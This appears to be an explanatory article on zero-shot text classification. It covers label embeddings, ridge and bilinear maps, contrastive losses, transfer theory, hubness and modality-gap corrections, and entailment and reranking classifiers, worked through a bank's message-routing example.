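# Zero-shot text classification: how neural classifiers handle categories absent from training, and how their errors are diagnosed

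## Classifying into categories that had no training examples

Zero-shot text classification is the task of assigning texts to categories for which the classifier had no labelled examples in training. The classifier instead compares the meaning of the text with that of each category's name or written definition. Common uses are sorting news articles by topic, product reviews by sentiment and customers' messages by intent (what the customer wants done). Labelling examples is slow and expensive, especially when it requires an expert, so zero-shot classification is attractive when there are many categories or they keep changing.

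Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, gave bank customers' intents as their example of a practical use for zero-shot classification. Suppose a bank sorts incoming messages into 76 categories, among them "exchange rate" and "lost or stolen card", with a classifier trained on thousands of past messages. This morning it adds a 77th, "card swallowed by machine", because a batch of cash machines has started keeping people's cards. Messages about the problem are already arriving and have to reach the right team today, but nobody has labelled any of them.

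### Why an ordinary classifier has no output for a new category

The bank's existing classifier cannot assign messages to a category that had no training examples, because of how its last layer works. The network turns a message into a vector $h$, which is a list of numbers. For each category $k$, it also stores a vector of weights $w_k$ of the same length. The score of category $k$ is the dot product $w_k \cdot h$, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The network picks the category with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers in $w_k$ in small steps so that messages labelled $k$ score high on $k$ and other messages score low.

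After training, the classifier has 76 weight vectors. The new category has no vector, so it gets no score. An engineer could add a 77th vector filled with random numbers, but its scores would be arbitrary until it was trained on labelled messages. Without such training, the classifier will still give "My card went in and never came out" one of the 76 old labels, perhaps "lost or stolen card". Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* that classifiers that assume every text belongs to a training class generally mislabel new topics in this way.

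This is frustrating because a new employee could recognize these messages from the name "card swallowed by machine" alone, but the classifier doesn't use the name. It represents each category as an index, such as 12 or 40, so if the bank renamed all its categories to gibberish and retrained on the same messages, it would get the same classifier.

### Scoring a text against the meaning of a label

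A classifier can handle categories absent from training by taking the label as an input. The model computes a compatibility score $F(x, \ell)$ from the text $x$ and the words $\ell$ that name or define the category, instead of looking up a stored vector. The caller supplies a label set, which contains all the candidate classes for the text. The model scores the text against each label and predicts the one with the highest score.

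The simplest zero-shot classifier differs from the ordinary one only in where it gets each category's vector. The ordinary classifier computes the score $w_k \cdot h(x)$, taking $w_k$ from a table that can be filled only by training on labelled examples. The zero-shot classifier computes $g(\ell) \cdot h(x)$, where $g$ is a function that turns the label's words into a vector. Because $g$ learned its parameters from large amounts of other text, it can produce a vector for "card swallowed by machine" the first time anyone types the phrase. Adding a category means adding a string to a list, without changing any weights.

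Vectors of this kind are embeddings: they represent texts or labels in such a way that similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for the arithmetic. Let the message "The ATM kept my card" have the embedding (3, 4), and let the labels have these:

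| Label | Embedding | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| card swallowed by machine | (4, 3) | 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| lost or stolen card | (5, 0) | 15 | 15 / 25 = 0.60 |
| exchange rate | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 / 25 = 0 |

Every vector here has length 5, so the product of any two lengths is 25. The classifier predicts "card swallowed by machine", although the only word that label shares with the message is "card", which also appears in "lost or stolen card".

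We can obtain $F$ from an embedding model, which encodes the text and label separately and then compares the two vectors, or from a cross-encoder, which takes in both together and outputs a single score for the pair. Either way, the classifier relies on the words of the label for information that labelled examples used to provide, so a badly chosen name causes errors that it could never have caused in the bank's old system.

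### Where the idea came from

Three groups published versions of this idea in 2008 and 2009. The version closest to the bank's problem is by Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), who called it dataless classification in *Importance of Semantic Representation*. They complained that text classifiers treated labels as "atomic identifiers", although people can sort documents well from the label names alone. Their system represented each text and each label name by the Wikipedia articles most related to its words, then gave the text the label with the nearest representation.

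Chang and colleagues tested their dataless system on ten two-way choices between internet newsgroups, such as baseball against politics, and on twenty between subcategories of the question site Yahoo! Answers. Without any labelled text, it classified 85.29% of the newsgroup posts and 88.62% of the Yahoo! questions correctly. A naive Bayes classifier, which learns which words are typical of each class, reached 71.71% and 84.34% after training on ten labelled examples. With a hundred examples, it overtook the dataless system, at 92.41% and 94.37%. When Chang and colleagues removed Wikipedia and matched texts to label names by shared words only, the dataless system's accuracy fell to about 66% on both collections, so most of its advantage over random guessing came from Wikipedia.

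Those results are good, but the questions were easy, since guessing gets half of all two-way choices right and most of the pairs were far apart in meaning. The researchers also had to edit the label names, expanding "os" to "operating system" and "mac" to "macintosh apple", and dropping words like "misc". They singled out Christianity against religion in general as difficult. They concluded that dataless classification struggles when a category has a more specific definition than its name suggests, a problem that has persisted since.

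Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, worked on character recognition and on a ranking problem from drug discovery. Their method could recognise classes of digits left out of the training set. They also anticipated an agent that receives a specification of a learning problem before attempting it with few or no examples, much as a prompted language model does.

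Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues introduced the name "zero-shot learning" a year later, in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*. They described each class by a list of properties. In their illustration, a dog is furry, has a tail, cannot breathe underwater, eats meat and is not slow. A model that learns to predict these properties can name an animal it has no training examples of, as long as someone has listed that animal's properties.

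Palatucci and colleagues used brain scans instead of texts in their experiment. Nine people thought about 60 concrete nouns while a scanner recorded their brain activity, and online workers answered 218 questions about each noun ("is it manmade?", "can you hold it?"). The researchers trained the system on 58 nouns, then had the system match a scan for one of the two remaining nouns to the right word of the pair. It chose correctly 80.9% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The quality of the descriptions mattered a good deal. With the same scans and learning method, accuracy fell to 69.7% when the researchers used a cruder description of each noun, based on how often it appears near common words in web text. They also proved what they believed to be the first formal guarantee that a classifier can recognise a class absent from its training data.

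### Three settings and two definitions

Researchers have since used "zero-shot" for tests of very different difficulty. A class is "seen" if the classifier's training data includes labelled examples of it, and "unseen" otherwise.

In the most lenient setting, the model trains on seen classes and chooses only among unseen classes at test time. Yin and colleagues noted that a 2018 study of intent detection by Xia and others used this setting. For the bank, this would mean that someone had already separated messages about new problems from those about old ones, which is a large part of the job.

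More realistically, seen and unseen classes compete for the same message, for example 76 old categories and one new one. Training biases the model towards the categories it had examples of. In the brain-scan study by Palatucci and colleagues, when the left-out noun competed with the 59 nouns used in training, it came first in 12 of 540 trials, where guessing would give 9. It came first more often, 26 times, when it competed with a separate collection of 940 nouns, where guessing would give less than one. The researchers attributed the poor result against the training nouns to a bias towards whatever resembles the training data, which probably also explains the difference between the two tests. Yin and colleagues counter the same bias by changing how their system chooses when a seen and an unseen label both look right. It picks the seen label only if its probability is higher by more than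 0.05.

In the remaining setting, the classifier has no task data. For example, a bank that opens tomorrow may have a list of 77 category names but no labelled messages.

Yin and colleagues reduced this variety to two definitions. Under the restrictive one, the classifier has labelled examples for a set of seen classes $S$ but not for a set of unseen classes $U$, and must choose among $S \cup U$. All the classes must belong to the same aspect, which is the kind of question the labels answer, such as what the text is about or what emotion it expresses. Under the wild definition, a classifier for a label set $Y$ "never sees Y-specific labeled data in its model development", and the aspect may also be new. In their restrictive test, a system trains on five of the ten topics in a Yahoo! dataset and then sorts questions into all ten. In their wild test, it gets no training set and must use the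 same model to classify text by topic, emotion and the needs of people in a disaster (water, shelter, medical assistance). In their view, systems that trained on seen intents and met only unseen ones at test time, like the one by Xia and others, satisfy only the restrictive definition because they stay within one aspect.

Even the wild definition assumes that someone has named the category. If cash machines began paying out forged notes and no label covered this, a zero-shot classifier would still return its highest-scoring label. Detecting that a text belongs to no listed class is a separate problem, open-set learning, which Costache and colleagues distinguish from zero-shot classification for this reason.

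Today's models are presented as zero-shot in the wild sense. In *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) write that the goal became generalising to unseen tasks, not only to unseen classes, after 2021, when OpenAI's image model CLIP raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 11.5% to 76.2%. Vendors have sold text classifiers that are meant to do this since September 2026. These typed decision models return a probability for each option the caller supplies and generate no text. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) give a typical request: which of three departments should handle this support ticket? The caller sends a short label and a written definition for each option with the request, and the vendor cannot have trained on a label set that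 a customer has only just made up.

Establishing whether a model strictly meets the definition is harder. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of 22 public datasets that includes one of bank messages with 77 categories, uses "zero-shot" to mean that no labelled examples from its tasks were used in training or model selection. Aarab avoided models whose makers list those datasets as training targets, but concedes that some overlap may remain, because the datasets are public and the makers only partly document their pretraining text. Saying that a model "never sees" a category therefore means only that its developers did not deliberately train it on examples of that category. The bank's own messages from this morning are a cleaner test than any public dataset, though a model trained on another bank's labelled messages would still have had more relevant training than "zero" suggests.

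### Counting errors, and what may lie behind one

Researchers measure a classifier by comparing its predictions with gold labels, the answers recorded in the dataset. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match. For example, a dataset might contain 100 messages, 90 with the gold label "exchange rate" and 10 with "card swallowed by machine". If a classifier labels 4 of the 10 swallowed-card messages correctly, labels the other 6 "exchange rate", and mislabels 1 exchange-rate message as "card swallowed by machine", it gets 89 + 4 = 93 messages right, an accuracy of 93%.

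Macro-F1 gives more weight than accuracy does to the six swallowed-card messages that the classifier missed. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right, here 4 out of 5 for swallowed cards, or 0.8. Recall is the share of the class's messages that the classifier found, here 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53, which is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average would be. The same calculation for "exchange rate" gives 0.96. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, 0.75, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. A classifier that answered "exchange rate" every time would have an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of 0.47. Aarab makes macro-F1 the main measure for this reason, and reports accuracy too because most other work does.

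Both measures treat the gold label as correct, but a prediction can differ from it for five reasons. The model may have misread the text, as when it puts "The machine ate my card" under "restaurant payments". The gold label may be wrong by the bank's own definitions (label noise), as when a hurried annotator chooses "exchange rate" for a message that plainly reports a swallowed card. The text may be ambiguous. "I haven't had my card since I used the cash machine" fits both a card the machine kept and a card the customer dropped, so two competent employees who know the definitions could defend different labels. The labels may overlap in meaning. If the bank also has a category "cash machine problem", a swallowed card belongs to both categories, and the label set has no rule for choosing between them. Finally, the annotators may have followed a convention that the label name does not state,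 such as filing every card swallowed abroad under "travel support".

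## Placing texts and label names in one vector space

The classifier uses an embedding model to encode each label once and stores the resulting vectors. When a text arrives, the classifier encodes it with the same model and predicts the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the text's vector. Most implementations first scale all vectors to length 1, so that the cosine is a dot product.

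For the bank with 77 categories, the network runs 77 times before the first message arrives, then once per message, followed by 77 dot products that take almost no time. A cross-encoder runs 77 times for every message. The drawback of the faster method is that the embedding model compresses each message into one vector without any information about the labels. The vector for "The machine in Lisbon ate my card" has to work whether the labels are about cards, countries or moods.

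Cosines are not probabilities. A system that needs probabilities can put them through a softmax, as in the formula that *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) gives for the image model CLIP:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(x,\ell_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(x,\ell_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$, the temperature, controls how strongly the probability is concentrated on the top label. The swallowed-card message had cosines of 0.96, 0.60 and 0 with its three labels. The right label gets a probability of 48% at $\tau = 1$ and 97% at $\tau = 0.1$. The ranking is the same at both temperatures, so $\tau$ changes only how confident the prediction looks.

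### Averaging word vectors

The simplest encoder looks up each word of a text in a table of pretrained vectors and averages them. The vector for "card swallowed by machine" is the average of four entries. Methods such as skip-gram learn this table from a large collection of text by adjusting each word's vector to predict the words that tend to appear nearby. Yin and colleagues note that the 2018 intent-detection system by Xia and others represented its labels by sums of word vectors, which point in the same direction as averages and so give the same cosines.

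This method needs no labelled texts, but it ignores word order, so "the shop refunded the bank" and "the bank refunded the shop" get the same vector. It also gives "bank" the same vector whether the word refers to a river or to money. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) keeps the procedure but replaces skip-gram vectors with vectors from a transformer, a network that computes a word's vector from the words around it.

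### Fitting a map on seen classes

Sometimes the text vectors and label vectors come from different places. The text might be a list of word counts, and the label a list of properties such as "involves sport". A bilinear map makes them comparable:

$$F(x, y) = x^\top W y$$

If $x$ has $d$ entries and $y$ has $a$, then $W$ is a $d \times a$ table of weights. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how much text feature $i$ counts as evidence for label property $j$. We can read the formula as mapping the text into the label space ($x^\top W$) and then taking the dot product with $y$.

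Palatucci and colleagues fitted $W$ by ridge regression, which looks for weights that move each training input close to the vector of its correct label, with a penalty on large weights:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ is a training input, the same row of $Y$ is its label's vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This method learns each property separately, and the nearest-neighbour step then weights all properties equally, although some distinguish the classes much better than others.

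Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, fitted the final scores instead. Let $S$ hold the vectors of the seen labels, one per row, and let $T$ hold the target scores, +1 where text and label match and −1 where they don't. Their solution is

$$W = (X^\top X + \gamma I)^{-1}\, X^\top T S\, (S^\top S + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The middle term, $X^\top T S$, adds up the evidence linking each text feature to each label property, counting matching text-label pairs as positive and the others as negative. The inverse on the left corrects for text features that often occur together, and the one on the right does the same for label properties. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ keep the weights small. To classify into new classes, the user replaces the old label vectors with those of the new classes and keeps $W$ unchanged. Training takes one line of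 code, and Romera-Paredes and Torr reported improvements of up to 17% over the best earlier methods on three standard datasets.

Other systems of that period, including DeViSE, ALE and SJE, used ranking losses, according to *Trading-off Information Modalities in Zero-shot Classification*. A typical ranking loss adds a penalty whenever a wrong label scores above the right one or within a set margin below it.

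### Contrastive training

Current sentence encoders learn the space from pairs of related texts instead of labelled classes. A pair might be a question and its answer, or a headline and its article. Aarab names E5, GTE, BGE and Qwen3-Embedding as the main model families, and describes contrastive pretraining on the scale of a billion examples as one of the methods behind them.

Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the unit-length vectors of the two texts in pair $i$. The usual contrastive loss is

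$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the softmax probability of text $i$'s true partner among all $N$ candidates. Moving true partners together raises the numerator, and moving wrong partners away shrinks the other terms in the denominator, so both lower the loss. Without those other terms, the encoder could get a perfect score by giving every text the same vector. The logarithm makes the penalty close to zero when the probability is near 1 and very large when it is near 0.

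The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly training pushes away each wrong partner. Suppose the true partner has a cosine of 0.8 and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.1. With $\tau = 0.05$, the wrong partner at 0.6 gets a probability of 1.8% and the one at 0.1 gets less than one in a million. The push on each is proportional to its probability, so it falls almost entirely on the one at 0.6.

Each batch is therefore a small classification problem with a label set that is probably new to the encoder, which makes it good practice for zero-shot classification. But for each text, the loss treats every text in the batch except the paired one as a wrong match. If two customers' questions about stolen cards are in the same batch, the loss pushes each question away from the other's answer, even if that answer fits equally well.

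Mehta and Harchaoui connect the learned score to how often two items occur together in the pretraining data, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. On this account, a label scores high for a text if similar texts often came paired with phrases like the label.

### Why unseen labels work, and when they don't

The ordinary classifier is the special case of the bilinear map in which each label's vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. $W y$ is then a single column of $W$, the old weight vector $w_k$, and a new label selects a new, untrained column. When the label vectors carry meaning, a new label instead reuses weights already trained on the seen labels.

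For example, suppose label vectors have two axes, sport and money. The map was trained on football and banking stories, and someone then adds the label "sponsorship". The map places a story about a shirt deal at (0.6, 0.8).

| Label | Vector | Cosine with the story |
|---|---|---|
| football (seen) | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| banking (seen) | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| sponsorship (unseen) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.99 |

The classifier chooses the unseen label, "sponsorship", because the map learned to detect sport from football stories and money from banking stories, and recognizing sponsorship requires only those two abilities.

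With a third axis for wrongdoing, football becomes (1, 0, 0), banking becomes (0, 1, 0), and the new unseen label, doping, is at (0.6, 0, 0.8). Every training story had a target of zero for wrongdoing. Ridge regression computes the weights for that axis by multiplying a matrix by the column of targets, so the weights are all zero too. A doping story still lands at (1, 0, 0), even if it is full of words like "steroids" and "banned". Its cosine is 1 with football and 0.6 with doping, so the classifier predicts football.

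The doping label's vector described the category well. The error came from the mapping of texts to vectors, which training had never required to represent wrongdoing. Transfer fails when a new label depends on a distinction that the training labels never required. Adding tennis and insurance as seen labels wouldn't help, however many stories came with them, because telling them apart from football and banking doesn't require detecting wrongdoing.

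The billion pairs used to train a sentence encoder surely include stories about wrongdoing, but the same arithmetic suggests that the encoder would still have a weaker version of the problem.

If topic alone is enough to match each text with its partner, the contrastive loss does little to train the encoder to distinguish complaints from praise.

### What the theory guarantees

Palatucci and colleagues asked how many properties a system can get wrong and still name the unseen class. Their proof assumes that every property is a yes/no question and that no two classes have the same list of answers. A separate linear classifier learns each property, and the proof treats these classifiers as independent. The system then picks the class whose list differs from the predicted one in the fewest places.

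A class whose list is far from all the others can survive more mistakes. Let $m$ be the number of mistakes it can survive, except with a small probability $\gamma$ that another class lies closer. With $p$ properties, each classifier may then have an error rate of $m/p$. Standard learning theory gives the number of examples a classifier with $d$ inputs needs to reach that rate with probability $1-\delta$:

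$$M \ge \frac{p}{m}\left[4\log\frac{2}{\delta} + 8(d+1)\log\frac{13p}{m}\right]$$

The probability of naming the unseen class correctly is then

$$(1-\delta)^p \cdot P(\text{at most } m \text{ mistakes}) \cdot (1-\gamma)$$

These numbers differ greatly from those in the brain-scan experiment, which had 218 properties and 500 inputs. If a class could still be recognised despite ten mistakes, the formula would require several hundred thousand training examples, and the researchers had fewer than 60. The middle factor would be about 0.58 because the expected number of mistakes is also ten, so the guarantee could never reach 60%. The proof shows that recognising unseen classes is possible under its assumptions, but it can't explain why the experiment worked.

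It also does not cover the doping example, because learning theory of this kind applies only to new examples from the same source as the training examples. A wrongdoing classifier trained only on football and banking stories can answer "no" every time without making a mistake on them. It then meets any required error rate but is wrong about every doping story. The guarantee therefore depends on error rates carrying over from seen to unseen classes, which is the hard part to ensure.

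Romera-Paredes and Torr addressed this by treating every text–label pair as one long vector containing the product of each text feature with each label property. These vectors are distributed differently for seen and unseen labels, even if the texts come from the same source. Existing theory bounds the error on unseen labels by the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the two distributions. The distance is zero when the new label vectors are the same as the old ones. When every new label vector is at right angles to every old one, the bound exceeds 1, which makes it useless, and they conclude that no transfer is possible. A label "perjury" at (0, 0, 1) would be such a case, since the map would give it a score of zero for every text. "Doping" lies between these extremes because its sport component transfers. Romera-Paredes and Torr left open how the distance depends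 on the label vectors in such intermediate cases.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, gave an exact answer for classes that combine known attributes. Their example is photographs of water birds and land birds against water and land, but the arithmetic also works for the news stories. Suppose bank fraud joins the seen labels. Write each class as four entries: football, banking, clean, wrongdoing. Then doping is a combination of the seen classes:

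$$\underbrace{(1,0,1,0)}_{\text{football}} - \underbrace{(0,1,1,0)}_{\text{banking}} + \underbrace{(0,1,0,1)}_{\text{bank fraud}} = \underbrace{(1,0,0,1)}_{\text{doping}}$$

The coefficients, 1, −1 and 1, add up to 1. Mahajan and colleagues proved that a model that fits the seen combinations perfectly also extends to any new combination that can be built this way, and that extending beyond those is impossible in general. Adding one label that differs in the right respect therefore helps the model extend to new combinations more than adding any number of tennis stories.

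Their proof assumes that each attribute contributes separately to the probability of a text, so that wrongdoing shows up in sports stories just as it does in banking stories. This is doubtful for news. Fraud stories mention ledgers and doping stories mention urine samples, so a classifier trained on fraud would have to recognize doping from the words the two topics share, like "investigation".

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what embeddings must look like for linear classifiers, such as label vectors, to recognise every combination of concepts after training on only some of them. Under common training methods, and if retraining on a different suitable subset leaves the predictions unchanged, an embedding must be a sum of one part per concept, and changing one concept must move it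 at right angles to the movement from changing another. For example, adding wrongdoing to a story would have to shift its embedding by the same vector whether the story is about sport or banking. Uselis and colleagues found some of this structure in the image encoders of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and the models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

The theory by Mehta and Harchaoui fits today's encoders more closely because it needs no seen classes. It divides the error into three parts. The first comes from information about the class that is in the input but would be missing from its caption. The second comes from the mismatch between the caller's wording of a label and the actual captions of such inputs, and the third from the limited number of pretraining pairs and prompts. But the theorem assumes that an input would have the same captions in pretraining as in use, so it doesn't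 cover an encoder whose training pairs never mentioned doping.

Some limits also remain however well a model is trained. Mazzetto et al. (2022), in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, derived a lower bound on the worst-case error of even the best map from attributes to classes, and showed that the bound predicts how standard methods behave in practice.

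### Hubs: labels that attract too many texts

A hub is a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many others. In a classifier, for example, the label "general enquiry" might be the nearest label to messages about cards, loans and exchange rates. In *Improving Zero-Shot Learning by Mitigating the Hubness Problem*, Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014) found hubs when they mapped items into a space of word vectors. The hubs pushed the correct labels down the list of neighbours.

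Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most distances are nearly equal, so a slightly more central position can make a vector the nearest one to many others. If all vectors have length 1, a label's average cosine with the texts equals its dot product with the average text vector. A label closer to the average text therefore scores higher on average, whatever the texts are about.

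Ridge regression adds to the problem because its penalty shrinks the mapped texts towards zero. A football story that belongs at (1, 0) might land at (0.4, 0). Its straight-line distance is then 0.60 from the football label but only 0.32 from a vague label at (0.3, 0.3). Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it still picks football. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, recommended mapping the labels into the space of the examples instead. They proved that this reduces hubness under a simple model of the data, and it improved accuracy in both tasks they tested, word translation and image labelling.

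The standard test counts how often each vector appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the others and computes the skewness of those counts. Skewness is zero when the counts are symmetric around their average, and large when a few vectors have very high counts. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, ran this test with $k = 10$ on four pretrained sentence encoders. Skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet posts. It was below 2 on AG News and about 2 on questions from Yahoo! Answers, which had been part of the encoders' training data. The hubs included ten blank posts, each among the nearest neighbours of more than a hundred texts.

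Nielsen and Hansen then reshaped the embeddings and replaced distances with the probability that two texts are each other's neighbours. On 20 Newsgroups, this lowered skewness to about 2 and cut the error rate by a relative 7% to 9%, in one case from 31.8% to 28.9%. The error rate barely changed on the other two datasets. The study shows that the space has hubs, but it does not show that label names become hubs, because the classifier compared texts only with labelled texts.

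For label names, we can count predictions directly. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the $C$ labels from fewest to most predictions, and let $m_r$ be the count of the label in position $r$:

$$G = \frac{2\sum_r r\,m_r}{C\sum_r m_r} - \frac{C+1}{C}$$

$G$ is 0 when four labels share 100 messages equally, 0.5 when the counts are 5, 10, 15 and 70, and 0.75 when one label gets every message. The test needs no gold labels, but it can't distinguish a hub from a category that really is common. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) similarly notes that researchers have developed many ways to reduce hubness but paid little attention to whether it is always harmful. The bank should compare the counts with a small hand-labelled sample before attributing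 any imbalance to the model.

Recent encoders still have hubs. *GICDM* (2026) reports them in all the image and audio embeddings it examined. Even in the least affected case, the most frequent 1% of points appeared in neighbour lists more than four times as often as the average point, and 10% of points never appeared. For text, *HypRAG* (2026) describes a search test with 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries, each returning ten passages. These 69,800 results could include at most 70% of the passages. When the encoder represented each text by the vector of its opening marker, the results included only about 2,550 passages, and 97.45% were never returned. Averaging the vectors of all the words also produced severe hubness.

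One remedy, the inverted softmax, divides each label's score for a text by that label's total over all texts. Suppose "general enquiry" scores 0.70, 0.72 and 0.71 on three messages, and "exchange rate" scores 0.40, 0.69 and 0.41. The vague label, "general enquiry", scores highest on all three. Dividing by the totals, 2.13 and 1.50, changes the second message's scores to 0.34 and 0.46, so its label becomes "exchange rate", while the other two messages keep theirs. The full method exponentiates the scores first. It needs a batch of messages, and it also penalises a label that correctly applies to many of them.

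### Texts that land away from their labels

The inverted softmax helped only a little in *Closing the Modality Gap in Zero-Shot HAR* (2026), a study of human activity recognition from motion sensors. With a poorly aligned encoder, it raised macro-F1 marginally and lowered accuracy in some configurations. Skewness never exceeded 1, the conventional threshold for hubness, and the study attributes the remaining problems to a gap between the sensor vectors and the label vectors.

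A map trained only on seen classes can be expected to shift texts in this way. The doping story landed at (1, 0, 0) when its label was at (0.6, 0, 0.8), so it missed by (0.4, 0, −0.8), towards football and away from wrongdoing. One can test for a shift by averaging the mapped vectors of some held-out labelled texts from an unseen class and subtracting the label's vector. If the difference is much larger than it is for seen classes and points towards one of them, the map has shifted the new texts.

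Sato and colleagues found that correcting the shift by moving the two groups of vectors together can lower accuracy. CLIP places images and texts in separate clusters. Let $g$ be the average image vector minus the average text vector. The simplest correction subtracts $\alpha g$ from every image vector and adds $\alpha g$ to every label vector. Across ten image datasets, the gap shrank steadily as $\alpha$ increased, while accuracy rose at first and then fell.

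The correction can change a prediction because predictions depend on the differences between labels' scores. If the right label leads by 0.02, and the correction adds 0.01 to its score and 0.05 to a competitor's, the classifier picks the competitor. Ignoring the final rescaling to length 1, the correction changes the score of label $t_c$ relative to the other labels by $-\alpha\, g \cdot t_c$. This removes part of the advantage a label gets from resembling the average image, but adds a bonus for resembling the average text. A small correction can therefore make the comparison between labels fairer, while a large one can create new hubs.

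Sato and colleagues checked this at $\alpha = 0.5$. The labels the formula favoured were mostly those that received the most predictions (average rank correlation 0.74), and they also received most of the newly wrong answers (0.78). Methods that close the gap by further training did better, maintaining or improving accuracy with some exceptions. In those exceptions, predictions had usually become more concentrated too, but this is only a correlation.

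The evidence for this kind of shift comes from images and sensors, where different networks encode the inputs and the labels. A text encoder normally uses one network for both, which removes the most obvious cause. But a three-word label and a 300-word complaint are very different inputs, and the encoder could well place them in different regions. The bank can check for the harmful part of such a gap without any gold labels, by averaging each label's cosine similarity over a few thousand messages and looking for labels whose average is suspiciously high.

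## Judging text and label together: entailment models, rerankers and language models

Unlike an embedding model, a model that processes the message and the label together can use each to interpret the other. In "The machine in Lisbon ate my card", the important word is "ate" for the label "card swallowed by machine", but "Lisbon" for a label like "problem abroad".

Transformers do this through attention. They split the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a vector. Each layer updates the vector of token $i$ with a weighted average of vectors computed from the other tokens. The weight on token $j$ is

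$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where the network computes $q_i$ and $k_j$ from the two tokens, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. In an embedding model, $m$ runs over the tokens of one text. In a joint model it runs over the message and the label, so the vector for "ate" can take in information from "swallowed".

Cross-encoders need a lot of compute because they have to run once per label for every message. Language models and typed decision models can avoid most of this by putting all the labels into one prompt, though the prompt then grows with the label set. A request with 151 options takes about 2,300 tokens in the format used in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi and Saravia, 2026).

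Listing the labels together also lets the model compare them, which matters for an option like "none of the above". Li and Wagle (2026) report in *LLM-as-Jev* that a system scoring each option separately got 76.2% on JevBench, a public test for typed decision models, while their joint scoring got 81.4% with the same underlying model. However, the order of the options can affect the answer when they are listed together.

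### Entailment: turning the label into a claim

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. "A man is playing a guitar" entails "a man is making music", contradicts "nobody is playing" and is neutral towards "the man is famous". To classify with an entailment model, we use the message as the premise and build a hypothesis from each label. For the Lisbon message, the entailment probabilities might be:

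- "This text is about a card swallowed by a machine": 0.90
- "This text is about a lost or stolen card": 0.60
- "This text is about an exchange rate": 0.02

Each number comes from a separate run, so they needn't add up to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the highest number, or every label whose number is above some threshold if a message can have several labels.

Yin and colleagues wrote one template per aspect: "this text is about ?" for topics, "this text expresses ?" for emotions and "The people there need ?" for disaster messages. They filled the gap with either the label name or its definition from WordNet, a dictionary database. For example, the definition of "sports" is "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". They counted a label as correct if the model predicted that the text entailed either version. They noted that "the people there are starving"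 would be a more natural hypothesis for "food", but left such rewriting to others.

They trained separate versions of BERT, an early pretrained transformer, on each of three entailment datasets, MNLI, RTE and FEVER. They merged "neutral" into "non-entailment", leaving a yes/no decision. In the wild test, they applied these models directly. In the restrictive test, they trained them further on the seen classes, pairing each text with its own label as an entailed example and with the other seen labels as non-entailed ones. They did not use unseen labels as negative examples, which would have trained the model to reject them.

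Park and Lee (2022), in *LIME*, define confidence as a softmax over the entailment probabilities. With the three numbers above, that gives 46%, 34% and 19%, which greatly understates the model's certainty. With four labels, this formula can never give more than 48%, because probabilities can't exceed 1. But Park and Lee discarded predictions below 50% on datasets with up to 14 classes, so they presumably applied the softmax to the model's unbounded raw scores.

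### Reranking: treating the label as a search result

Search engines often retrieve candidate documents cheaply and then sort them with a slower model, the reranker, which scores how relevant each document is to the query. Aarab reuses rerankers as classifiers by making the text the query and the labels the documents. Qwen3-Reranker, for example, is a language model prompted to judge relevance. Its score compares the raw scores ($z$) of the answers "yes" and "no":

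$$s = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(z_{\text{no}})}$$

If the label "card swallowed by machine" gets a score of 3.0 for yes and 1.0 for no, its relevance is 0.88. If "lost or stolen card" gets 2.0 for yes and 1.5 for no, its relevance is 0.62.

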